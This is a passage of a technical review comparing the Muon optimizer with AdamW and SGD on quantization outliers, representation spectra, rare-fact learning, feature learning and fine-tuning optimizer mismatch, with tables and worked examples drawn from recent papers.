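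Results for quantization-aware training (QAT) are mixed. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) tried Muon at very low precision and found that it converged no better than AdamW, and sometimes slightly worse, with larger oscillations near the rounding thresholds in some layers. The Muon runs used AdamW's learning-rate schedule, which may not have suited them. Thomassen (2026), in *Mapping the Schedule × Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training*, trained small models from scratch and rounded only the weights. At 30 million parameters and full precision, Muon beat AdamW by 0.032 bits per byte of text, about ten times the increase in loss from 6-bit rounding. At that precision, how well an optimizer trains the model can easily matter more than how well the model tolerates rounding.

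### Large models in block formats

Some large Muon-trained models use block formats such as MXFP4 instead of row-wise rounding. During training, *DeepSeek-V4* converts its 4-bit expert weights to 8 bits before multiplying, so its use of 4-bit weights is not evidence that its activations would work at 4 bits.

*VR-SparseQuant* (2026) provides a closer test with a successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose released version uses 4-bit expert weights and 8-bit activations. When the paper's method also reduced the activations to 4 bits in all the linear layers it tested, the model scored higher than the released version on two of four benchmarks. This suggests that a large Muon-trained model can remain useful with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) if the format and rounding method are suitable. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not remain useful under plain row-wise rounding.

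According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), this model also departs from the usual Muon setup by replacing Adam on the embeddings and prediction head with momentum followed by Sinkhorn balancing, which evens out the sizes of the rows and columns of each update. Balancing the columns still gives each residual coordinate its own scale, so replacing Adam this way does not fully remove the special treatment of the stored axes.

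AdamW-trained models can work in block formats too. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) trained a 16-billion-parameter model with AdamW in MXFP4. After 160 billion tokens, its loss was only 0.61 percent higher than a 16-bit run's. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that outliers gradually settled into the same few coordinates ("hot channels") and added a correction for them. Outliers that stay in known coordinates are easier to handle separately, as Dettmers and colleagues had already done by keeping them in 16 bits.

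## Measured differences in what the models learn

Rotating a trained model's residual stream can remove most of its coordinate outliers without changing its outputs, so a model with fewer outliers may not have learned anything different. To find out whether the optimizer also changes what a model learns, researchers have measured how evenly activations and weights spread over directions, and tested models on corrupted inputs, new tasks and rare facts.

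### Outliers, spectra and features

Three claims about Muon are easy to merge: that it produces fewer coordinate outliers, flatter spectra and better features. The spectrum of a matrix is its list of singular values. For the table of one layer's activations, a flat spectrum means that the activations spread about equally over many directions, and a steep one means that a few directions dominate. Effective rank expresses this as a single number. For singular values σᵢ,

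qᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

A matrix with 100 equal singular values has an effective rank of 100. If one singular value accounts for 90 percent of the sum of squared singular values and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective rank is about 2.2.

Effective rank cannot show whether a dominant direction lies along a coordinate, as kurtosis can, because rotating the coordinates leaves the singular values unchanged. Lower kurtosis can also occur with a steeper spectrum. The SOAP models of He and colleagues had lower kurtosis than the Adam models, but their token representations were more similar to each other, which means a steeper spectrum.

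A large outlier can lower the effective rank. Suppose 1,000 coordinates vary independently with size 1, which gives an effective rank of about 1,000 over many tokens. If one of them always has the value 30, the effective rank drops to about 76. That constant value carries no information about the text, so the drop does not mean the model represents less. A high effective rank is also weak evidence by itself that a model has learned more, since random noise has a nearly flat spectrum and therefore a high effective rank.

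### Corrupted inputs and new tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested how useful the learned features were. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with 11 million parameters) and ViT-S (a vision transformer with 22 million). They also trained GPT-2-style language models with 124 and 354 million parameters on web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer but kept the number of epochs or tokens the same. They did not train the language models with SGD, which works poorly for such models.

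To test robustness, they used images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and text with artificial typing errors. To test transfer, they froze the image models and trained a linear classifier on their final features for each of four new datasets (satellite images, flowers, food and cars). The table gives average scores. Higher accuracy and lower perplexity are better.

| Model | Test | Adam | SGD | Muon |
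|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Corrupted images, accuracy | 28.5 | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| ViT-S | Corrupted images, accuracy | 54.1 | 49.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Text with typing errors, perplexity | 39.7 | – | 37.9 |
| GPT-2, 354 million | Text with typing errors, perplexity | 33.6 | – | 31.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Transfer to four datasets, accuracy | 73.3 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| ViT-S | Transfer to four datasets, accuracy | 74.1 | 72.4 | 75.0 |

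Muon had the best average in every row, but its lead over the better of the two older optimizers was under two points in the image tests. On ResNet-18, SGD was slightly ahead for blur and for digital corruptions such as compression.

These results do not establish that Muon's features are especially robust, because the tables list no scores on clean data. A model that does better on clean images or text will usually do better on slightly damaged ones too. In the language models, Muon's advantage on text with typing errors is about 0.05 nats per token, and a lower loss on clean text could account for all of it.

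Ruan and colleagues tested how well the language models transfer by fine-tuning all their parameters on three sets of instructions, using Adam for every model. The Muon-pretrained models had lower perplexity on all three sets. For the smaller model, the largest gap was 51.9 versus 45.8, but the standard deviations over three training runs were 6.9 and 5.6. For the larger model, the gaps were at most 0.6, with one run per optimizer. In other fine-tuning experiments, described in the next section, models pretrained with AdamW did better.

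### Margins and effective rank inside the models

Ruan and colleagues then looked for differences in the hidden layers. For layers before the last, they fitted a linear probe that predicts the model's final logits, the scores it gives to each possible answer, from the hidden state. The logit margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. If those logits are 5.0 and 3.2, the margin is 1.8, and a disturbance must reduce it by more than 1.8 to flip the prediction.

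Muon had the largest margin in most layers of ViT-S and the smaller GPT-2 model. In the last layer of ViT-S, the average was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. In the larger GPT-2 model, averages over all layers were almost equal, at −3.04 with Muon and −3.07 with Adam. (Negative averages are normal in language models, because many of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary may be plausible continuations.)

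Margins also depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doubles the margin without changing any prediction, so a difference of 5 percent may only reflect more confident outputs. Ruan and colleagues also describe the margins as measured on corrupted inputs in the main text but on clean inputs in the appendix, so it is unclear which data they used.

The differences in effective rank were larger, at least in the smaller models:

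| Model | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 1.86 | 3.39 | 6.88 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 11.12 | – | 16.00 |
| GPT-2, 354 million | 28.34 | – | 29.67 |

Muon's advantage over Adam fell from 44 percent in the smaller language model to 5 percent in the larger one, although the larger model had only one run per optimizer. In ViT-S, SGD had nearly twice Adam's effective rank but was five points less accurate on corrupted images and had lower average transfer accuracy, so a higher effective rank does not always mean better features.

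Some of the difference between Adam and Muon may come from outliers. Ruan and colleagues did not measure kurtosis or any other property of individual coordinates, and they do not mention subtracting the average activation before computing the spectrum. If they did not subtract it, a large constant activation would lower Adam's effective rank even if the rest of the representation were as varied as Muon's. Recomputing the spectra after subtracting the average and removing any massive activations would show how much of the difference remains.

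### A theorem about margins and rank

Ruan and colleagues proved that Muon gives larger margins and higher effective rank than Adam in a simplified classification problem. The problem has m groups of n equally common classes, much as dogs and cats each include many breeds. The input for each class has one entry of size a shared with its group and one entry of size b unique to that class, with 0 < a ≤ b. A single weight matrix, which starts at zero, turns the inputs into logits. The proof models Adam as sign descent and Muon as exact orthogonalization, both without momentum and with infinitely small steps, and assumes that m and n grow without limit at the same rate.

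Under these assumptions, Muon has a larger average margin and a higher effective rank than sign descent at the same training loss. It also beats gradient descent, except when training continues to an extremely small loss.

The proof depends on the ratio ρ between how strongly the logits separate groups and how strongly they separate classes within a group:

Muon: ρ = √(1 + a²n/b²)

Sign descent: ρ = 1 + an/b

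With a = b and n = 100, ρ is about 10 for Muon and 101 for sign descent. If there are also 100 groups, the effective rank formula gives about 1,960 for Muon and 109 for sign descent, out of a possible 9,999. Compared with sign descent, Muon learns distinctions within a group, such as beagle versus retriever, more strongly relative to distinctions between groups, such as dog versus cat. At the same loss, Muon therefore has the larger margin, because a class's closest rival belongs to its own group.

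The theorem compares models at equal loss, whereas the experiments compare them after equal training. The theorem also assumes that each group and each class has its own input coordinate. The Muon calculation holds for any set of perpendicular feature directions, but sign descent depends on the coordinate axes, so its result could change if the features were not aligned with them.

### Facts as outer products

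Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, explain Muon's advantage by how a network stores facts. An associative memory is a matrix W that returns the right answer vector vᵢ when multiplied by a key vector kᵢ. It can store many facts as a sum of outer products, each a column vector times a row vector:

W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, then Wkⱼ = vⱼ, because every other term contains a product kᵢᵀkⱼ that is zero.

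Their example has two facts. The key for "the capital of France" and the answer "Paris" are both (1, 0), while the key for "the capital of Italy" and the answer "Rome" are both (0, 1). The correct memory matrix W is then the identity. Suppose the French fact occurs 100 times as often in the training data. If W starts at zero and the loss is the squared error, the direction of steepest descent is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. SGD therefore learns Paris 100 times as fast as Rome. Muon sets both singular values of this matrix to one, so it learns the two facts equally fast.

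This example doesn't separate Muon from Adam, because sign descent also turns the entries 100 and 1 into 1 and 1. A difference appears if we turn all the vectors by 45 degrees, so that the French key and answer are (1, 1)/√2 and the Italian ones are (−1, 1)/√2. The descent direction becomes

| | |
|---|---|
| 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 49.5 | 50.5 |

All four entries are positive, so the sign update is a matrix of ones. Multiplying that matrix by the Italian key gives zero. Sign descent therefore learns nothing about Rome until it has learned Paris to 99 percent. Muon's update is still the identity matrix. Adam's dependence on the stored axes can thus affect which facts a model learns first, as well as where outliers appear.

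Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for K facts with perpendicular keys and perpendicular answers, where some facts are more frequent than others. After a single step large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability of 1 − ε, the worst-learned fact has almost the same probability with Muon, whereas its probability with gradient descent approaches zero as K grows. Sign descent can match Muon or fail in the same way as gradient descent, depending on how the keys and answers lie relative to the axes.

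The proof covers many steps only for Muon. It also assumes perpendicular keys, which require at least as many dimensions as facts, and large language models store far more facts than they have dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, however, the average angle between the keys of 3,000 facts was close to 90 degrees, so the assumption may hold approximately.

### Which weight matrices benefit

If this explanation is right, Muon should help most in the matrices that store facts. Earlier research had found that facts are stored in the feed-forward layers and in the value and output matrices of attention, which determine what information a head copies and where it writes that information. The query and key matrices determine only which tokens a head attends to.

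Wang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter language model for 10,000 steps with Muon on some matrices and Adam on the rest. The last column shows how much of the improvement from full Muon each combination achieved.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
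| First feed-forward matrix | 3.717 | 58% |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 3.702 | 62% |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 3.565 | 100% |

The query and key matrices have as many parameters as the value and output matrices, so size cannot explain why using Muon on them helped so much less. The individual shares add up to more than 100 percent, so the benefits partly overlap. An earlier version of the paper (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also gives full results for a gated feed-forward layer, which has a third matrix. With this layer, the value, output and feed-forward matrices together accounted for 95 percent of the improvement, but no single feed-forward matrix accounted for more than 27 percent.

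Over ten random seeds, Muon gave the value, output and second feed-forward weight matrices flatter spectra than Adam did from the start of training, with less variation between seeds. Muon also flattened the spectra of the query and key matrices, but using it on them barely improved the loss, so a flatter spectrum alone does not ensure a large improvement in loss.

Measuring activations in these runs could also have shown which matrices produce outliers, but Wang and colleagues did not do so. The output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix write to the residual stream, and Kaul and colleagues had found outliers in the coordinates where the weights writing to the stream are largest. It remains unknown whether the matrices that benefit most from Muon are also the ones in which Adam causes outliers.

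### Rare biographies

Wang and colleagues tested rare facts directly by training a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, such as where each was born, studied and worked. How often each person appeared in the training data followed a power law, with a few people appearing very often and most appearing rarely. The researchers scored the first token of each answer.

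For people who appeared often in the training data, Muon, Adam and SGD with momentum all quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy. For people who appeared rarely, SGD did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon was clearly the best. Using Muon only on the value, output and feed-forward matrices greatly improved results for rare people, while using it only on the query and key matrices helped little. When the frequencies were more equal, Muon's average advantage shrank.

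Another experiment used a task that depends mainly on the query and key matrices, in which the model must infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Muon had no clear advantage over Adam on the rare cases. This supports the view that Muon's benefit for rare data comes from the matrices that store associations.

### Learning features together or one by one

Learning everything at the same pace can also be a disadvantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) mainly compares Muon with gradient descent, which has a simplicity bias, meaning that it tends to learn simple solutions before complex ones.

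The theory uses a network that multiplies its input by two matrices with no nonlinearity between them. The correct product of the matrices has singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, each the strength of one component of the task. The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs and very small starting weights already aligned with these components. Under gradient descent, the learned strength σₖ of each component then follows

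dσₖ/dt = 2σₖ(sₖ − σₖ)

Growth is slow at first because σₖ is tiny, and the time σₖ takes to reach sₖ is roughly proportional to 1/sₖ. With simplified Muon, which has no momentum and orthogonalizes exactly, every σₖ grows as t² until it reaches sₖ, so the time is proportional to √sₖ.

If two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, gradient descent has learned only about 2 percent of the weak one by the time it has learned 99 percent of the strong one. Simplified Muon brings both to 1 at the same time, when the weak component is fully learned and the strong one is a quarter learned. Dragutinović and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified form of attention, gradient descent learns one head at a time, while simplified Muon learns all of them together.

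### Two competing features

A spurious feature predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Dragutinović and colleagues created one by adding to images of handwritten digits a single bright pixel whose position revealed the digit. A small convolutional network could then learn to identify the digit by either its shape or the pixel. To see which it used, they tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated a different digit.

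The network trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier than the one trained with SGD, which relied on the shape for longer. By the end of the standard run, when the two features disagreed, the SGD network usually classified images by shape and the Muon network by the pixel. The SGD network also reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel.

The result reversed when the pixel was bright enough. SGD learns the stronger feature first, so it resists a weak spurious feature but is vulnerable to a strong one. Muon learns both together, so it picks up a weak spurious feature sooner but still learns the shape when the pixel is bright. This may explain why Muon did better in earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues, where the spurious feature was dominant. However, the comparison across brightness levels uses each network's best accuracy during training, and stopping at that point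 in practice would require test images without the spurious feature.

### Finding a shared rule

The other experiments tested whether a model finds one rule that covers many cases. In the first, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven encodings and had to produce the same four output vectors through seven output layers. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of encoding and output layer. The network trained with SGD learned a shared solution that also worked for the other 35, while the network trained with simplified Muon fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on the rest.

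Gradient descent favours the shared solution because the gradients from all the combinations that use it add up, so it grows fastest. Orthogonalization removes this advantage. With SGD, the shared hidden matrix had a rank of about 4, which is the number of dimensions the task needs. Its effective rank was much higher with simplified Muon, and in this case the flatter spectrum was a sign of memorization.

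The second experiment used ordinary Muon and a two-layer transformer. The model had to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the SGD model could also count in steps of −2 (for example 1, 7, 5, 3), but the Muon model did poorly at this. The result was the same when the researchers held out a different step or used more attention heads.

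These findings are compatible with Muon's advantage on rare facts. Someone's birthplace cannot be inferred from other people's birthplaces, so learning it separately does no harm, but a counting rule is useful because it applies to unseen cases. Real text requires both facts and rules, and the experiments are far too small to show which effect matters more in a large language model. Their main baseline is also SGD instead of Adam.

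An optimizer's rotation equivariance does not determine what a model learns. SGD and Muon are both rotation equivariant, but models trained with them learned opposite features from the same digits.

### What the comparisons held equal

A model trained with a faster optimizer can appear to have learned different features only because it is further along in training. The table shows what each group measured and what it kept equal between optimizers.

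| Study | Coordinate outliers | Spectra | Tests of performance | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes | Indirectly, through token similarity | Loss, rounding | Training steps |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | No | Ten benchmarks, rounding | Training tokens |
| Vlassis and colleagues | Yes | Only in how layers stretch errors | Three benchmarks, rounding | Validation loss, for rounding |
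| Ruan and colleagues | No | Activations | Corrupted inputs, transfer | Epochs or tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Weights | Rare facts | Training steps |
| Dragutinović and colleagues | No | Hidden weights in one task | Spurious features, shared rules | Training loss (near zero) in the task with seven encodings |

None of these studies measured outliers, spectra and how useful the features were in the same Muon-trained models. Park and colleagues came closest to testing whether fewer outliers mean better features, and their outlier-free model did slightly worse than the Adam model before rounding.

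Muon's advantage on rare facts could come from its speed. A model usually learns rare facts last, so at any fixed step a faster optimizer will tend to be ahead on them even if it learns facts in the same order. Comparing accuracy on people who appear rarely in the training data, at equal overall loss, would separate the effect of speed from a difference in what the optimizers learn. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that Muon's speed advantage over Adam falls from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If the benefit for rare facts comes mostly from speed, it should shrink in larger models too.

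Two models with the same loss can still differ in other ways. The Muon and AdamW models of Vlassis and colleagues had the same validation loss but responded very differently to rounding. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) found that AdamW and SGD moved a small transformer's weights along differently shaped paths even at matched loss. Neither result is about what the representations contain. The task with seven encodings gives the clearest evidence that the optimizer changes this content independently of speed, because both networks fitted the training data perfectly but only the SGD network learned the shared rule.

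## Fine-tuning with a different optimizer

After pretraining a language model, developers usually fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller dataset to teach it a task or a way of responding. Developers pretrained most openly available models with Adam or AdamW, so fine-tuning one of these with Muon means switching optimizers. Several groups found that switching makes the result worse, a problem called optimizer mismatch. Others found that it did almost no harm.

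### The crossed design

Comparing Adam and Muon on a single Adam-pretrained model cannot establish a mismatch, because if Adam does better, Muon may just be worse at fine-tuning. Researchers can separate these two explanations with a crossed design, in which they pretrain one model with each optimizer and then fine-tune both models with both optimizers. If matching matters, Adam should do better on the Adam-pretrained model and Muon on the Muon-pretrained one.

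According to Qu and colleagues, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, by Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI, was the first paper to report that fine-tuning gives worse results when its optimizer differs from the pretraining one, whether the switch is from AdamW to Muon or from Muon to AdamW. *MuonAll* (2025), which proposes a version of Muon for fine-tuning, instead describes the same paper as finding that Muon performed on par with AdamW when fine-tuning a public pretrained model. Both accounts can be right if the mismatch had too small an effect to show up on the public model.

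### Four combinations at 561 million parameters

Qu and colleagues repeated the crossed test with two 561-million-parameter models, each pretrained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text. They tuned Adam so that its model scored about as well as Muon's on a general benchmark. They then fine-tuned both models on WikiText-2, trying many learning rates for each combination and averaging three runs. Relative perplexity is the perplexity after fine-tuning divided by the perplexity before it.

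| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Relative perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Muon | 0.716 | 14.38 |
| Muon | Adam | 0.739 | 14.84 |
| Adam | Muon | 0.719 | 15.13 |
| Adam | Adam | 0.710 | 14.95 |

Both models reached lower perplexity when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain them, but the differences were small. Switching optimizers raised perplexity by 3.2 percent on the Muon-pretrained model and 1.2 percent on the Adam-pretrained one, or about 0.03 and 0.01 nats per token. These percentages don't show that the Muon-pretrained model started from a lower perplexity. Even after switching, it finished with slightly lower perplexity than the Adam-pretrained model that kept Adam.

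In the learning-rate sweeps, each optimizer's best rate was lower on the model pretrained with the other optimizer. Muon's best rate fell from 0.9 to 0.5, and Adam's fell from 0.03 to 0.009. Qu and colleagues conclude that large updates from the wrong optimizer disrupt what the model learned in pretraining. They tried no rate above 0.9, so Muon might have done even better on its own model at a higher rate.

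They trace the incompatibility to the implicit biases they proved for sign descent and Muon, which should leave weight matrices with different spectra. They checked this using the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Like the effective rank, it is higher when the spectrum is flatter. Throughout pretraining, the stable rank of the attention matrices was clearly higher in the model trained with Muon. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the same pattern in GPT-2 models, where the average stable rank over all linear layers was 114.7 for Muon and 65.8 for AdamW. These measurements show that the models differ, but not that this difference causes the incompatibility.

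### LoRA as a remedy

If a mismatch does harm by overwriting pretrained weights, limiting the changes should help. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to do this. It freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + sBA

Here s is a constant, B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank r is usually small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and BA can change the matrix in at most eight directions.

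Qu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, using a simplified version of LoRA where A stays fixed. They compare how large a change each optimizer needs to fit a new example exactly. Muon's change can be up to r times as large as Adam's when measured in Adam's norm, and Adam's can be up to √r times as large as Muon's when measured in Muon's norm. With r = 1, both need the same change.

On WikiText-2, LoRA shrank the gap between the optimizers by 39 percent for the Muon-pretrained model and 78 percent for the Adam-pretrained one. Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, on three kinds of data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

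| Test | Full, Adam | Full, Muon | LoRA, Adam | LoRA, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 61.66 | 57.37 | 59.64 | 59.57 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 35.57 | 34.35 | 27.85 | 29.47 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 67.52 | 67.57 | 67.37 | 67.40 |

LoRA removed the gap between Adam and Muon on GSM8K, but only about half of this came from better results with Muon, and the rest came from worse results with Adam. On HumanEval, LoRA made results much worse with both optimizers. LoRA therefore makes the choice of optimizer matter less, but ordinary fine-tuning with Adam still gave the best results in mathematics and programming.

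GSM8K is also the only test here with a large gap. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the difference of 1.2 points is two problems, less than the variation between runs. With T5-Base (a smaller language model) and CLIP, the average gaps under full fine-tuning were 0.4 and 0.5 points. Across all the tasks, Qu and colleagues estimate that LoRA improved Muon's score relative to Adam's by 0.72 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 1.04). None of these released models has a Muon-pretrained counterpart, so the tests cannot show whether the gaps come from a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers or from a general weakness of Muon in fine-tuning.

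Varying the rank gave mixed support for the explanation. On mathematics, Muon performed about as well as Adam at low ranks but worse at high ones, where LoRA resembles full fine-tuning. On a dataset of car photographs, Muon's lead over Adam grew with the rank. Qu and colleagues attribute this to a milder mismatch on that task, but they do not know what makes a mismatch mild or severe.

They also measured forgetting. After fine-tuning on mathematics, average accuracy on five commonsense tests fell from 63.5 percent to 56.8 percent with Adam and 55.4 percent with Muon. The model fine-tuned with Muon learned less mathematics and forgot more. Its weights also moved 2.4 times as far, but Muon's best learning rate on this task was five times Adam's, which could explain the extra distance without any incompatibility.

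### Learning against forgetting

One score per model can be misleading, because a model fine-tuned with a higher learning rate usually learns more of the new task and forgets more of what it knew. The learning-forgetting frontier is drawn by plotting each fine-tuning run by its loss on the new task and its loss on pretraining text, then connecting the runs that no other run beats on both. A run with a new-task loss of 2.0 and a pretraining loss of 3.3 is better than one with 2.2 and 3.4, but neither better nor worse than one with 2.2 and 3.1.

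Liu, Wang and Zhang pretrained small GPT-2 models with either AdamW or Muon, then fine-tuned each model with each optimizer on mathematics, programming and general instructions. Fine-tuning with the same optimizer as in pretraining gave the better trade-off frontier in all six combinations of model and dataset type. AdamW also beat Muon for fine-tuning Llama 2 7B.

Liu, Wang and Zhang found that full fine-tuning gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting than LoRA with the same optimizer. For every LoRA run, some full fine-tuning run learned at least as much and forgot less. This is compatible with Qu and colleagues' case for LoRA as a remedy, because they tested it with a mismatched optimizer, while Liu, Wang and Zhang used the matching optimizer for both methods. Full fine-tuning with the matching optimizer is the best choice in most of these experiments, and LoRA is mainly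 useful when that optimizer is not an option.

### The crossover with more pretraining data

In the largest study, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) instead tested which pretraining optimizer gives the better starting point for fine-tuning. They carried out nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, using models with 30 million to 600 million parameters trained on 150 million to 154 billion tokens. For each model size and amount of data, they took each optimizer's model with the lowest pretraining loss and fine-tuned it on four datasets at many learning rates.

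Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW, and it also had the better frontier after fine-tuning when there was little pretraining data. AdamW's frontier was better once there was enough pretraining data. The table shows the smallest tested number of pretraining tokens per parameter at which AdamW was ahead.

| Parameters | Alpaca (instructions) | GSM8K | MusicPile (music) | StackMathQA (mathematics) |
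|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the crossover comes at a smaller ratio in larger models, but the total number of tokens AdamW needs to catch up does not consistently fall as models grow. On StackMathQA, the crossover is at 9.6 billion tokens for the smallest model, 6 billion for the largest, and between 4 and 6 billion for the others. On Alpaca, it rises from 4.8 to 12 billion. Across all the models and datasets, the totals stay within about a factor of ten of each other. Large production models train on trillions of tokens, so if the trend continues to that scale, they are far beyond the crossover in both ratio and total tokens.

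The reversal also appeared when Li and colleagues pooled models pretrained with several learning rates and kept the best fine-tuning results, so it does not depend on selecting models by pretraining loss. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data delayed the crossover on some datasets but did not prevent it.

### The margin-to-spread ratio

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how easily a disturbance can change a model's predictions. Their margin-to-spread ratio is

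(correct logit − average wrong logit) / standard deviation of the wrong logits

If the correct logit is 10 and the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 5. Doubling every logit leaves the ratio at 5 but doubles the logit margin that Ruan, Zhang and colleagues used. In the language models, Muon's ratio was higher than AdamW's with little pretraining data but lower with a lot.

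Their theorem concerns a d × d associative memory that has to store N random facts. Both optimizers take one step from zero, and γ = N/d is the number of facts per dimension. When d is very large and γ is fairly large, the ratio for gradient descent divided by the ratio for Muon is approximately

(3π/8)(1 − 9/(10γ))

This is about 0.97 for γ = 5 and 1.07 for γ = 10, and it approaches 3π/8 (about 1.18) as γ grows. The limit comes from the singular values of a large random matrix. Their average is 8/(3π), or about 0.85, times their root mean square. Muon makes all the singular values equal, so its step aligns less well with the gradient, which reduces the average margin by that factor.

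The theorem compares Muon with gradient descent, not Adam, but Li and colleagues also simulated a sign update, the usual stand-in for Adam. The sign update's ratio rose relative to Muon's as γ increased, but was still only 0.93 times Muon's at γ = 64, the largest value they tried. The sign update never overtook Muon in the simulations, although AdamW did in the language models. More data also means something different in the theorem, where it adds facts to store rather than extending training on similar text.

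The measurements on language models are more informative, but they don't fully support the explanation either. Across 72 models, those with a higher margin-to-spread ratio tolerated random noise in their weights better (rank correlation 0.83). But the same noise raised the loss more in Muon's models at every model size and amount of data, including the small amounts of data at which Muon had the higher ratio. The ratio therefore works well for comparing models trained with the same optimizer, but less well for comparing optimizers. A simpler explanation also fits the crossover. Muon's models start with a lower loss, but their loss rises more when their weights are disturbed. With more data, their initial advantage shrinks and the extra rise in loss grows.

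### Whether Muon-pretrained models need Muon

Qu and colleagues found that switching optimizers for fine-tuning hurt both models, and hurt the Muon-pretrained one more. Li and colleagues found that AdamW always had the better frontier on AdamW-pretrained models, but that on Muon-pretrained models the two optimizers had nearly the same frontier and neither was consistently better. The results therefore conflict only for Muon-pretrained models. Li and colleagues made this comparison only with 60-million-parameter models on GSM8K, while Qu and colleagues used a larger model and Wikipedia text, and did not count forgetting in that test.

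A third crossed study has evidence for both sides. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 24 billion and 193 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on a broad mixture of instructions. They averaged scores on six benchmarks over three runs. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text, using one learning rate for all combinations of optimizers.

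| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Forgetting, 24 billion tokens | Benchmarks, 24 billion tokens | Benchmarks, 193 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | AdamW | 0.49 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| AdamW | Muon | 0.73 | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| Muon | AdamW | 0.36 | 17.0 | 24.7 |
| Muon | Muon | 0.38 | 18.8 | 27.6 |

The forgetting results resemble those of Li and colleagues. Fine-tuning with Muon caused much more forgetting than fine-tuning with AdamW in the AdamW-pretrained model, but the choice of fine-tuning optimizer hardly mattered in the Muon-pretrained one.

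Zhao and colleagues found little evidence of a mismatch penalty on the benchmarks. They mixed the optimizers within each training run, using a Muon update with some probability at each step and an AdamW update otherwise. Seven probabilities each for pretraining and fine-tuning gave 49 combinations. They then subtracted the average effect of each pretraining mixture and each fine-tuning mixture, so that any benefit from matching would remain. The remainders were small and had no consistent pattern.

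They did this only for the models trained on 24 billion tokens. For those models, the matched pairs in the table average 17.3 and the mismatched pairs 17.1. At 193 billion tokens, the averages are 24.8 and 23.3. Fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW raised the Muon-pretrained model's score by 2.9 points but did not raise the AdamW-pretrained model's score. This difference is much larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs. Each figure depends on a single pretrained model, but the result suggests that matching can matter more after longer pretraining.

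Learning rates explain part of the disagreement. When Zhao and colleagues continued pretraining on the original data, matched optimizers had a slight advantage at a fixed learning rate, but it disappeared once they tuned the rate for each combination. In any case, the choice of optimizer changed the loss by only a tiny amount, less than 0.002 nats. Learning rates don't explain the mismatch that Qu and colleagues found, because they also tuned the rate for every combination.

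The learning rate may explain more of the conflict between results on Llama 2 7B. Zhao and colleagues found that Muon beat AdamW by 3 points on average and by 1.9 points on GSM8K, where Qu and colleagues had found Muon 4.3 points behind. Zhao and colleagues list the same learning rate, 0.00005, for both optimizers on this model. In the sweeps by Qu and colleagues, that was Muon's best rate for mathematics, and Adam's best was a fifth of that. The shared rate may therefore have favoured Muon, although the much larger batches used by Zhao and colleagues could have raised Adam's best rate. The training data also differed, since one study used a broad mixture and the other used only mathematics. On five newer Qwen models, Zhao and colleagues found differences of less than one point between the optimizers.

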